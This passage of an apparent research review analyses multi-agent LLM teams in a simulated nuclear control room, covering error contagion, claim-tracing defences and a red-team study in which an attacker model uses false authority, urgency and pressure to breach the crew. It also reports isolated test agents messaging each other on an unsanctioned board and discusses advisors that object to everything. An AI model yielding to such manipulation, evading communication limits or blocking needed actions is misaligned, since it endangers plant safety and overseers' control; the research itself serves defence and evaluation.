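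Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them elsewhere in their analysis. After they accounted for the other features of each design, the trace-level factor on its own did not predict success (*p* = 0.66). The ranking is still plausible, because an orchestrator that compares answers may remove a mistake that would remain if software merely joined the answers together. But neither 4.4 nor 17.2 is a sound basis for estimating how often a plant crew would fail, and neither measures how a particular error passes from one agent to the next.

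### Larger teams, repeated runs and cost

In a hazardous plant, a team's average score matters less than whether it handles the same event correctly every time. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, using 89 command-line tasks and one, three, five and seven agents. The three-agent team had a solver, a tester and a summariser. The five-agent team added an agent to explore the system beforehand and another to approve the result, and the seven-agent team also separated planning from execution. Each agent passed on only a short summary of its work.

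| Results with GPT-5-mini | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, on average | 29.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| Of the tasks solved at least once, share solved in every run | 42% | 46% | 36% | 46% |

Accuracy rose up to five agents and then fell, largely because of timeouts, which increased from about three with a single agent to 50 with seven. Consistency did not improve with team size, and every team solved fewer than half of its tasks reliably. The dip in consistency at five agents may only reflect that Sander and colleagues ran that team more often, which makes it harder to succeed every time. Adding roles did not make up for the weakness of GPT-5-nano, whose accuracy stayed near 10% at every team size.

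The three-agent team did 15% better than the single agent when a task counted as solved only if the result passed all its tests, but only 3% better when measured by the share of individual tests passed. The team also wrote about twice as many tokens. When Kim and colleagues gave a centralised team and a single agent equal budgets on 20 tasks from the same benchmark, the team did 19% worse. The two teams were organised differently, but the contrast suggests that some of the benefit attributed to roles may come from the extra computing.

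More recent models show a similar pattern. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on mathematics, science questions, programming, tool use, and questions that require information from several documents. A centralised team averaged 68.2 points and a single agent 66.7, but the team cost almost six times as much to run. Automatically improving the single agent's prompt raised its score to 68.3 at no extra running cost.

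Most of the team's advantage came from the questions about several documents, where it scored 61.6 and the single agent scored 52.6. When the researchers told the single agent to reason step by step, it reached 61.0 on these questions, so the earlier comparison with a poorly instructed agent had overstated the team's advantage.

But teams don't have to be more expensive. Cai and colleagues also tuned a team's prompts and choice of models together, so that easier roles could use smaller models. This team averaged 70.4 points at about the same cost as the single agent. The tests were mostly self-contained questions, not hours of plant operation, but they show that a fair comparison requires tuning both designs first.

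### Chain of command and direct messages

A designer who chooses a team still has to decide who may contact whom. *Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) studies this choice in a simulated Mars base with 93 agents in seven layers, from the base commander down to the controllers of rovers, airlocks and a small nuclear reactor.

In the strict setting, agents may message each other directly only along the chain of command. If a geologist wants help from the robotics engineers, the software forwards the request through the operations director or the commander and records it. The alternative setting adds approved shortcuts. For example, the life-support, power and maintenance groups may each write directly to the data and AI group, and the geologists may also contact the communications group and the laboratory. The software logs these messages too.

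Routing every message through one office lets its holder see all the traffic, but it adds a message to each exchange and makes that office a bottleneck. Wang reports that approved shortcuts reduced this overhead in some situations without making operations less reliable. In a nuclear crew, the equivalent would be a direct line from the turbine operator to the reactor operator for a few kinds of urgent report, copied to the senior operator. The evidence for shortcuts is limited because the 13 scenarios require plans and schedules, such as how to isolate a leaking section of the habitat. By default, the score for these plans deducts nothing when a plan breaks a safety constraint.

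The simulation also varies who leads. In one setting, the operations director leads on ordinary days, a scientist leads expeditions and the commander takes over in an emergency. Each machine has a main operator and a backup. If each is independently unavailable 10% of the time, the machine has no operator 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But LLM agents that depend on the same model service would often go offline together, so a backup agent may add much less protection than it would if the absences were independent.

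### Matching the team to the work in a plant

The scaling study partly supports Hildebrandt's case for giving each agent less to read. Single agents failed to use a fact they had already established and needed for the current step in 16 to 25% of cases. The rate fell to 8.3% in centralised teams and 11.2% in decentralised ones, but was 24.1% in independent teams, so smaller workloads alone did not produce the improvement. It also required comparing or combining the agents' findings.

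Kim and colleagues kept the tools the same in every design, so they did not test whether giving each role fewer tools, as AOI does, helps. They conclude that teams suffer more on tasks with many tools, but the evidence is mixed. The relevant term in their equation is no longer statistically significant in the stricter analysis. Its sign is also hard to reconcile with the claim, because it implies that more efficient designs do relatively worse as the number of tools grows, and the single agent is the most efficient design. On the office tasks, which had the most tools (16), the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent.

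The drawbacks come from communication. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7. Their curve gives about 51 turns for a crew of five, but this is extrapolated from smaller teams. Misunderstandings and conflicting versions of the situation affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents received both instructions from the orchestrator and messages from their peers. If the NRT-Bench crew does resemble a hybrid team, these communication errors are the drawback its designers should watch most closely.

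A team therefore suits work with several streams of information that agents can examine separately, results that another agent can check, and enough time to combine them. A single agent suits a short chain of dependent steps, a situation that changes faster than messages can travel, or a task it already does well. Responding to the leak in the simulated reactor involves both kinds of work. Before the crew identifies the leak, one agent could follow the pressure and water level, another could look for signs of a faulty instrument, and a third could check the containment building for escaping steam. After that, the emergency procedure is mostly a sequence of steps, and dividing them among several agents would probably add delay and make confusion more likely.

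A designer could have several agents diagnose the leak and then have one operator carry out the procedure, with a second agent reviewing the operator's proposed actions. The review would add messages during the procedure, where extra messages are most disruptive, so it would have to catch enough serious errors to justify the delay.

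## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

Suppose the turbine operator again reports a closed valve as open, this time because it misread a screen. The reactor operator reads the report and repeats the claim in its own message about cooling. The senior operator may count the two messages as separate observations, although only the turbine operator checked the valve's status. Each further repetition makes the claim look better supported without adding evidence.

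*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same sequence. An unsupported claim enters other agents' prompts, they treat it as evidence, and repetition makes it seem more credible until the team agrees on something false. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents may also store an unverified claim and reuse it later.

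An error can spread even if no agent repeats its wording. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. A senior operator that writes only "secondary cooling is available" may have adopted the valve error without mentioning the valve, so searching the log for "valve open" would miss it.

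### A model of the spread

The amplification factors in the scaling study compare the results of whole teams. Xie and colleagues instead follow a single false claim from agent to agent, using mathematics similar to that of epidemics. Their model has four ingredients:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the false claim in round *t*.
- β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
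- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, because of a correction or because it forgets.
- *A* is a table of who reads whom. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 if it doesn't.

An agent's probability of holding the claim in the next round is:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The rest covers an agent that did not hold the claim but picked it up from at least one colleague. The product ∏ is the chance that the agent does not pick up the claim from any colleague it reads.

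While few agents hold the error, a simpler equation for the whole team is close enough:

**s**(*t*+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*)**s**(*t*)

Here **s** is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and *I* is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's own probability forward. Whether the error grows depends on the largest eigenvalue of *A*, written ρ(*A*), which measures how strongly the links feed messages back into the team. If every agent reads the same number of colleagues, ρ(*A*) equals that number. The error eventually changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round, so it grows at first if βρ(*A*) exceeds δ.

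### Five agents, three arrangements

As an illustration, suppose a team of five has β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. An agent that holds the error passes it to each reader 10% of the time and drops it 30% of the time.

| Who reads whom | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to all | 4 | 0.40 | 1.10 | Grows |
| Through a hub | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Dies out |
| Two-way line | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.87 | Dies out |

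An error can grow without everyone ending up believing it. In the full equation, each agent's chance of holding the error levels off at about 22% in the all-to-all team, because at that point corrections balance new adoptions.

The eigenvalue also does not account for where the error starts. If the hub makes the mistake, the expected number of agents holding it rises from 1 to 1.1 in the next round (0.7 for the hub and 0.1 for each of its four readers) before it starts to fall. If an outer agent makes the mistake, the number falls to 0.8 in the next round. In a crew that sends everything through the senior operator, a mistake by the senior operator is therefore more dangerous than one by the field operator, even when β and δ are such that both mistakes die out.

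The rule works badly for a one-way line, in which each agent reads messages only from the one before it. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) is 0 and the rule predicts no growth for any β, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

### Why fewer links may not mean less spread

Xie and colleagues found that β varies between arrangements, although the worked example keeps it constant. They gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They then fitted β and δ to the results.

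| Arrangement | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way line | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Line with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All to all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The hub has half the eigenvalue of the all-to-all team but almost twice the β, so βρ(*A*) is similar for both, at 1.34 for the hub and 1.48 for all-to-all. If the hub's β in the worked example were higher by the same proportion, βρ(*A*) would be 0.36 instead of 0.20, and the error would grow instead of dying out.

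Xie and colleagues intend β to describe how easily the agents accept a claim and *A* to describe the team's structure. If the two were separate, β should have stayed about the same. One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent that reads one message attends more closely to it than an agent that reads four does to each.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar effect on the sender's side. If each link always has the same influence, adding links makes an error more likely to spread. If each sender has a fixed total influence that it divides among its readers, the threshold for spread doesn't depend on the number of links. A designer can't tell whether removing links will help without knowing which assumption is closer to the truth.

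They also tested the case of equal influence per link with six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions. One agent started with a false answer. The average number of neighbours that accepted it was 0.67 when the agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. One third of the neighbours accepted it in each case, so the extra links did harm only by exposing more agents.

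That one-third rate came from the experiment's design. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source was and that its neighbour's report was 80% reliable, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had a source less than 80% reliable. The result therefore shows how exposure works under a fixed rule, but not how readily an operator agent would believe a colleague.

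A different weakness of the codeword test is that it measures copying rather than belief. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, which probably explains why the fitted δ is almost zero. A false valve position can conflict with a flow reading, which would give an agent a reason to reject it.

### Errors in working teams

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in one agent's instructions in each of six teams, which had three or four agents and were built with widely used software frameworks. By the end, every agent in five of the teams had adopted the claim, as had 89% of agents in the sixth. Several of the teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role, which did not stop the spread.

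This is close to a worst case, because an agent is supposed to trust its own instructions. When the researchers instead inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs in most settings, although one team doing mathematics problems accepted it in 47%. More persuasive hostile messages succeeded in at least 77% of runs in five of the six frameworks. An honest misreport by the turbine operator probably falls between these cases, since it is not designed to persuade but comes from the agent responsible for that information.

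In the two teams with a hub, an error planted in the manager reached every agent, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of 15.9% in one team and 9.7% in the other. No agent has the same opportunity to filter out the hub's mistakes as the hub has to filter out a worker's.

Topology alone did not explain the infection rates. Under hostile messages, the same two hub teams ended at 42% and almost 100%. Software details, such as how messages are routed and what is added to each agent's prompt, may matter as much as the pattern of links.

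Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time, a property they call *consensus inertia*, but their evidence is weak. When they intervened at message 2, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of work based on the error, and by message 6 it had produced 3.9. This shows that more work has to be redone after a late correction, but not that the agents resist late corrections more.

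### Different roles, same direction

If the agents have different jobs, their viewpoints might cancel out an early mistake. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested this with social bias instead of factual errors. Each of 70 scenarios described three people of different age, sex and race, and the agents had to say how likely they were to favour each one, such as for a visa or an organ transplant. Four agents answered in turn, and each read the reasoning of those before it.

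The researchers measured how lopsided the answers were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all three people have equal chances and 1 if one person is certain to win. Changing the chances from 60/20/20 to 70/20/10 raises it by half. The coefficient rose from one agent to the next in chains of identical agents. It also rose when the agents played a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer and a merchant, or worked as a judge, an analyst, a "reflector" and a summariser.

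The reflector is the role most like a safety advisor, because it evaluates the other agents' analysis. With some models it reduced the bias slightly, but the last agent in the chain then increased it again. The agent that writes the final answer can unintentionally overrule a reviewer in the middle of the chain.

Mixing models didn't solve the problem either. In teams where the agents had more links, four layers of agents produced a coefficient 2.04 times the first agent's with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

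In one of the paper's examples, an accurate but irrelevant statement started the process. The statement, added to a visa scenario, was that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and the later agents treated its reasoning as confirmation. In a control room, a true remark that a certain gauge has failed before could have the same effect during a real leak.

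A rising Gini coefficient in these results means that the agents became more certain. That is a fault here because the fair answer is supposed to be an even split, but in a control room growing certainty is desirable if the first diagnosis was correct. The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the bias itself is not very surprising. Different job titles did not make the agents check each other's reasoning independently, and this is the finding that applies to a plant.

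### The value of a second source

Removing links between agents can stop a false claim from spreading, but it can also block a correction or evidence. Niu and colleagues calculate this effect for agents that settle a question by majority vote. If each agent is right 65% of the time, an agent must hear from 16 others for the majority vote to be right 90% of the time. By the same formula, an agent in a crew of five is right about 76% of the time if it hears from all four others, but only 65% of the time if it hears from one. The calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. Niu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which teams with moderately sparse links suppressed errors while keeping useful information.

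An experiment on damaged messages makes the case for extra links more strongly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs and, in most of them, made some messages late, outdated, incomplete, altered or lost. They compared three teams:

- In the *sequential* team, a worker's evidence went through a verifier to a final decision-maker.
- The *flat* team had the same line plus a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker.
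- In the *hierarchical* team, a supervisor gave the worker its task and checked the evidence itself.

With faulty messages, the flat team completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The flat team's advantage came partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers left the copy of the evidence on its direct link undamaged. This protection failed when the same fault reached every copy. A second copy of the turbine operator's report on the misread valve would repeat the error, so the crew needs to look at the valve again.

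Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when the message had lost part of its content but was still readable. A comparable failure on a control-room bus would be a report that reads "pump available" after losing the words "if power is restored".

Losing information did less harm if the agents could obtain it again. In one set of website administration tasks, the researchers removed an observation while the worker was still using its tools. Of 110 such runs, 82 later received another observation, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. A crew that rereads the gauges at every time step has a similar chance to recover, unlike one that relies on a single summary.

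*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) appears to contradict Zhou and colleagues. With one faulty agent in the team, average scores fell by 5.5 in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. These results come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the explanation is still useful. The agent at the top of each hierarchy saw answers from several agents working on the same subtask, so it could notice when one differed. The supervisor in the 2026 experiment depended on evidence from one worker. A hierarchy seems to resist errors when the person or agent at the top can compare separate sources, and to offer little protection otherwise.

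### Tracing where a claim came from

Xie and colleagues designed a defence that checks the messages between agents and leaves the links unchanged. Software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence. It can label the remaining claims as uncertain and pass them on, or check them against outside evidence first.

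The record also shows who introduced each claim and who only repeated it. With it, the senior operator in the valve example could see that both messages come from one observation.

| Defence against a planted error | Final results free of the error | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Label uncertain claims | 89% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Also check uncertain claims from hub agents | 93% | 30,800 | 180 s |
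| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,600 | 218 s |

The tokens and times are averages for runs that produced a usable, error-free result. Without any defence, only about 2% of runs in a related test ended free of the error. The version that uses the fewest resources provides most of the benefit, but in one of the hub teams the share of runs that ended free of the error fell to 58% against one kind of hostile message. Even this version took almost a minute longer than self-review, which could be too slow once a plant is losing water.

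When the researchers let the software detect bad claims but not block them or send them back, only 3% of results were free of the error. A safety advisor that can only advise is in a similar position, because it can identify a false claim but can't remove it from the discussion.

The defence also mainly slowed the spread rather than stopping it. In one hub team, the least resource-intensive version cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the error at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But βρ(*A*) remained above δ in every defended team for which Xie and colleagues report it. Under their model, the error would therefore keep growing slowly if the run continued, and a control room runs for much longer than these tests.

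### What restricting message rights should do

A rule that stops one role from writing to another removes a link from *A*. In the worked example, changing from all-to-all messages to a hub halves the eigenvalue. This doubles the β above which errors grow, from 0.075 to 0.15.

The rule can let the advisor read the operators' messages. Suppose the other three operators write to the senior operator and the advisor, while the advisor writes only to the senior operator, who writes to everyone. The largest eigenvalue is then about 2.30, only slightly higher than for the simple hub, and with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3 the error still dies out. If the advisor also wrote to everyone, its own mistakes could return to it through more loops.

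These predictions depend on β and δ staying the same, but the restrictions could change both. Agents that receive fewer messages may trust each one more, which would raise β, and agents that can't contact each other can't correct each other, which would lower δ. The model also treats all messages alike, although a report that the valve is open is more likely to spread an error than a query about whether it is. Allowing queries between all roles but limiting reports might keep most of the corrections while removing many of the harmful repetitions.

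Message rights can limit the spread of an error only if agents have no other way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

Nobody appears to have directly tested message rights, meaning limits on which types of message each role may send, in a control-room team. Lee and colleagues vary the guardrails, the advisor's authority, what the attacker can see and the accident scenario, but not these limits. The frameworks that Xie and colleagues compare differ in their software as well as in the links between agents, and Niu and colleagues change the links but not the types of message. A direct test would plant the same false reading in the same crew under several sets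 of message rights, then count how many agents rely on it and how often one of them rechecks the gauge.

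## What happened when a safety advisor was added to a simulated control-room team?

Researchers have tested the safety advisor more directly than message rights. Lee and colleagues ran the NRT-Bench crew with and without an advisor, using two language models. The advisor probably prevented many accidents in one of the conditions they tested, but across all the conditions together it made no clear difference with either model. They conclude that an advisor can protect a crew running on one model and harm a crew running on another, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

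### How the sessions worked

In each session, another AI system played an attacker and sent the crew hostile messages for up to ten turns. In most of these messages, the attacker falsely claimed authority, insisted that something was urgent, or applied gradual pressure. After each turn, the attacker received a shortened account of it. If the plant lost a critical safety function, the session ended and counted as a breach. The *breach rate* is the share of sessions that ended in a breach. Almost all breaches happened within the first three turns, so an advisor had little time to step in.

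The main experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and each model played all five roles in its own tests. Both are small for their generation, though the paper calls them frontier models, and a larger model might make a better advisor.

Lee and colleagues varied the state of the plant (steady at full power or with the small leak described earlier), the ten optional guardrails (all off or all on) and the advisor (absent or advisory-only). This gave eight conditions. Each model went through 72 sessions in each condition, two for each of 36 attack plans, apart from a few lost to simulator errors. All the runs of a model used a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

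Even with the guardrails off, the lookup table and the simulated human approver stayed in place.

### Breach rates with and without the advisor

| Model | Plant | Guardrails | No advisor | Advisor | Change (points) | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Steady | Off | 26.4% | 18.1% | −8.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Steady | On | 20.8% | 1.4% | −19.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Leak | Off | 23.6% | 40.3% | +16.7 | 2.2 |
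| GPT-5.4 mini | Leak | On | 29.2% | 29.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Steady | Off | 38.2% | 33.3% | −4.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Steady | On | 33.3% | 43.1% | +9.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Leak | Off | 40.8% | 33.3% | −7.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Leak | On | 44.4% | 33.3% | −11.1 | 1.4 |

The breach rates come from the paper. The last column is calculated from those rates, as are the other standard errors, averages and probabilities below. Lee and colleagues give confidence intervals for each model's overall breach rate but not for the advisor's effect.

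The researchers infer that the protection a language-model advisor gives depends on the model behind it, so a designer can't treat the advisor as a fixed rule. Their evidence comes mainly from the steady plant with guardrails on. There, adding the advisor cut the breach rate from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, they found that the Claude Haiku 4.5 advisor approved a "substantial fraction" of the requests that relied on false authority, while the GPT-5.4 mini advisor vetoed the same requests.

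That inference is reasonable. Judging from the logs, an advisor could do harm by approving a request that the senior operator doubts, since the approval may settle the matter. But the paper doesn't report how many such approvals there were. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a gullible advisor from that of a gullible crew, because changing the model changed both the advisor and the operators. Separating them would have required putting a Claude advisor in a GPT crew, or the reverse.

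### How much could be chance

The difference between two breach rates would vary somewhat if the experiment were repeated, and its *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For two groups of 72 sessions it is:

SE = √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/72 + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/72]

*p*₀ is the breach rate without the advisor and *p*₁ is the rate with it. For GPT-5.4 mini in the steady plant with guardrails on, the rates 0.208 and 0.014 give a standard error of 5.0 points, so the drop of 19.4 points is 3.9 standard errors. If an advisor had no effect, a difference of at least two standard errors would still appear in about one comparison in 20.

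The 19.4-point drop, from 15 breaches to one, is unlikely to be luck. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 4,000 comparisons, or about once in 500 after allowing for the eight comparisons in the table.

The other changes are much less certain. With GPT-5.4 mini, breaches rose from 17 to 29 when an advisor was present during the leak with guardrails off. Across eight comparisons, there is roughly a 20% chance that at least one difference would be this large by luck, so the result is less convincing than it would be alone. The paper's main example uses the rise with Claude Haiku 4.5 as evidence that an advisor can do harm, but that evidence is weaker still. The increase was seven breaches in 72 sessions, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

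These calculations treat all 72 sessions as independent, but two attempts at the same attack plan may tend to end the same way. If they always did, each condition would contain only 36 independent results. The drop of 19.4 points would then be only about 2.8 standard errors, and the rise of 16.7 points about 1.5. Lee and colleagues warn that their most dramatic result comes from one condition at one seed and needs repeating.

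#### The average effect

Averaged over the four pairs of conditions, the breach rate with GPT-5.4 mini was 25.0% without the advisor and 22.2% with it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 39.2% without the advisor and 35.8% with it. The 95% interval for the change runs from −9.5 to +3.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and from −11.3 to +4.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was too small to distinguish a useful reduction from no effect or slight harm.

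These averages contradict the simple version of the paper's interpretation, that the advisor helps one model and harms the other. The two average effects differ by less than a point. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the advisor in three of the four comparisons, and the exception was the rise of 9.8 points.

The models do seem to differ within particular conditions. In the steady plant with guardrails on, the advisor's effect was about 29 points more favourable for GPT-5.4 mini than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.1 standard errors). During the leak with guardrails off, it was about 24 points less favourable for GPT-5.4 mini (2.2 standard errors). Testing only the leak without guardrails could have led a researcher to conclude that the GPT advisor was dangerous and the Claude advisor useful.

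Weighting the four pairs equally is also a choice. A plant is steady almost all the time, so an owner who cares about how often the crew loses a safety function might give more weight to the steady conditions. An owner who wants an advisor mainly for accidents, which is why the human post exists, would look first at the results for the leak.

### A steady plant and a leaking one

With GPT-5.4 mini, the advisor's effect depended on the state of the plant. On average, the advisor lowered the breach rate by 13.9 points when the plant was steady and raised it by 8.3 points during the leak. The gap between these effects is about 3.2 standard errors, which is too large to ignore, but the pattern was noticed after the fact and so deserves less trust than a planned comparison.

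Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower breach rate than GPT-5.4 mini in only one condition, the leak with guardrails off and an advisor present. After inspecting sessions by hand, Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 became more conservative when the alarms multiplied. This doesn't explain much, because its breach rate was 33.3% both there and in three other conditions, two of which had no leak. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was the unusual one, at 40.3%, its highest in any condition.

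Another possible explanation is the way the simulator works. In the steady scenario, nothing is wrong with the plant and its readings stay within their normal range unless an agent changes something, so a crew that refuses every request will never lose a safety function. An advisor that objects to everything would therefore look excellent there. During the leak, however, the crew has to authorise safety injection, and such an advisor could delay or prevent it.

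If the GPT advisor tended to object and the Claude advisor tended to approve, the GPT advisor should help in the steady plant and do harm during the leak, and the Claude advisor should do the reverse. Most of the table fits this pattern. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the advisor on average raised the breach rate by 2.4 points in the steady plant and lowered it by 9.3 points during the leak. But those two effects differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

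The conjecture would be easy to check by counting in the logs how often each advisor objected to actions that the plant needed. The paper reports only breaches, and in a steady plant either an advisor with good judgement or one that objects to everything could produce a low breach rate. The difference matters in operation because a crew would soon learn to ignore an advisor that always objected.

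### The guardrails

Averaged over the four pairs of conditions, turning on all ten guardrails lowered the breach rate by 6.9 points (about 2.0 standard errors) with GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points (about 0.5 standard errors) with Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify guardrails separately from the model they surround. They compare guardrails to an interface, because the checks depend on the model expressing its actions in a form the software recognises.

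This is a sensible warning for designers, but the evidence for it is again weaker than the change of sign suggests. The two average effects differ by 9.0 points, which is only 1.7 standard errors. Although the measured effect with Claude Haiku 4.5 was a rise, the true effect could easily be zero or a small reduction.

Separating the conditions with an advisor from those without one gives a clearer picture:

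| Average breach rate | Guardrails off | Guardrails on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no advisor | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, advisor | 29.2% | 15.3% | −13.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no advisor | 39.5% | 38.9% | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, advisor | 33.3% | 38.2% | +4.9 |

Without an advisor, the guardrails made almost no difference on average with either model. With GPT-5.4 mini, they lowered the rate by 5.6 points in the steady plant and raised it by the same amount during the leak. The entire average benefit for GPT-5.4 mini comes from the conditions with an advisor, where it is about 3.0 times its standard error. The averages without an advisor are uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the guardrails may have had a moderate effect there that the experiment did not detect.

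The paper's discussion obscures this pattern. It describes the guardrails' 11.1-point reduction for GPT-5.4 mini during the leak as occurring without an advisor, but the table of results shows that it occurred with the advisor present.

Lee and colleagues think one guardrail, the lock on protected alarms, explains why breaches were rare in sessions where an alarm on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor circuit's pressure, was at stake. The breach rates in these sessions were 7.8% with GPT-5.4 mini and 14.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But the optional lock was switched off in half of the conditions, so it can't be the whole explanation. In a later test with other models, Google's Gemma 4 lost a safety function in seven of 18 sessions of this kind, its worst result for any type of session.

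#### Could the advisor block an action?

The GPT advisor's reported vetoes are odd because the setting was advisory-only. The most likely explanation is the guardrail that gives the advisor's veto its own channel. An appendix to the paper describes this channel as meaningful only when there is an advisor, and lists the advisory-only setting as the case where there is one. This suggests that turning on the guardrails may have given a nominally advisory agent some power to block.

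The experiment may contain two different tests, because the advisor could only advise with the guardrails off but may have been able to stop an action with them on. With the guardrails off, adding the advisor raised the breach rate by an average of 4.2 points with GPT-5.4 mini and lowered it by 6.2 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, but neither change is much larger than its standard error. With the guardrails on, adding the advisor lowered the rate by 9.7 points with GPT-5.4 mini and by 0.7 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the 9.7-point reduction is larger than chance would usually produce, and all of it comes from the steady plant.

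On this reading, the drop from 20.8% to 1.4% is evidence that an advisor with the power to block actions helps, and NRT-Bench gives no clear evidence that advice alone does. This reading would also explain why the guardrails seemed to work only when an advisor was present. Alternatively, the advisor may only have given advice, and the paper may use "vetoes" loosely to mean objections that the senior operator chose to follow. In that case, the drop shows that advice can be very effective in at least one situation.

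The guardrails may also have given the advisor's approval more weight. They required two people to agree to a high-impact action. If the advisor could count as one of them, an advisor that believed a false claim of authority would have made that agreement easier to get. This could explain why breaches rose with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the steady plant, but not why they fell by 11.1 points during the leak under the same guardrails.

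None of this replaces a test of the two veto settings. Without one, a designer deciding how much power to give the safety advisor has no direct comparison to use.

### Replaying the same messages

In the main experiment, the attacker composed new messages for each model, so a difference between the models could reflect chance differences in the attacks as well as the crew's judgement. The paper in some places describes the attacks as identical for both models, but elsewhere gives the differences between them as the reason for a further test. To remove this source of variation, Lee and colleagues replayed the messages from 149 recorded sessions to each model in the same order.

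| Breach rate by kind of message | GPT-5.4 mini, main experiment | Claude Haiku 4.5, main experiment | GPT-5.4 mini, replay | Claude Haiku 4.5, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| Gradual pressure | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| Urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| All sessions | 23.7% | 37.5% | 11.4% | 8.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was 13.8 points worse than the other model in the main experiment but 2.7 points better in the replay. The replay gap is only 17 breaches against 13, well within chance, so it doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 is safer. But the reversal means the large gap in the main experiment may not be a stable difference between the two models.

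Both rates also fell sharply. A recorded attacker can't adjust to the crew's replies, which probably made the replay easier to withstand. The researchers also made some of the recordings against one particular model. They don't name it when discussing this limit, but the outcomes they describe for the recordings match GPT-5.4 mini better than Claude Haiku 4.5. If it was GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 faced messages shaped by another model's replies, which would give it an advantage.

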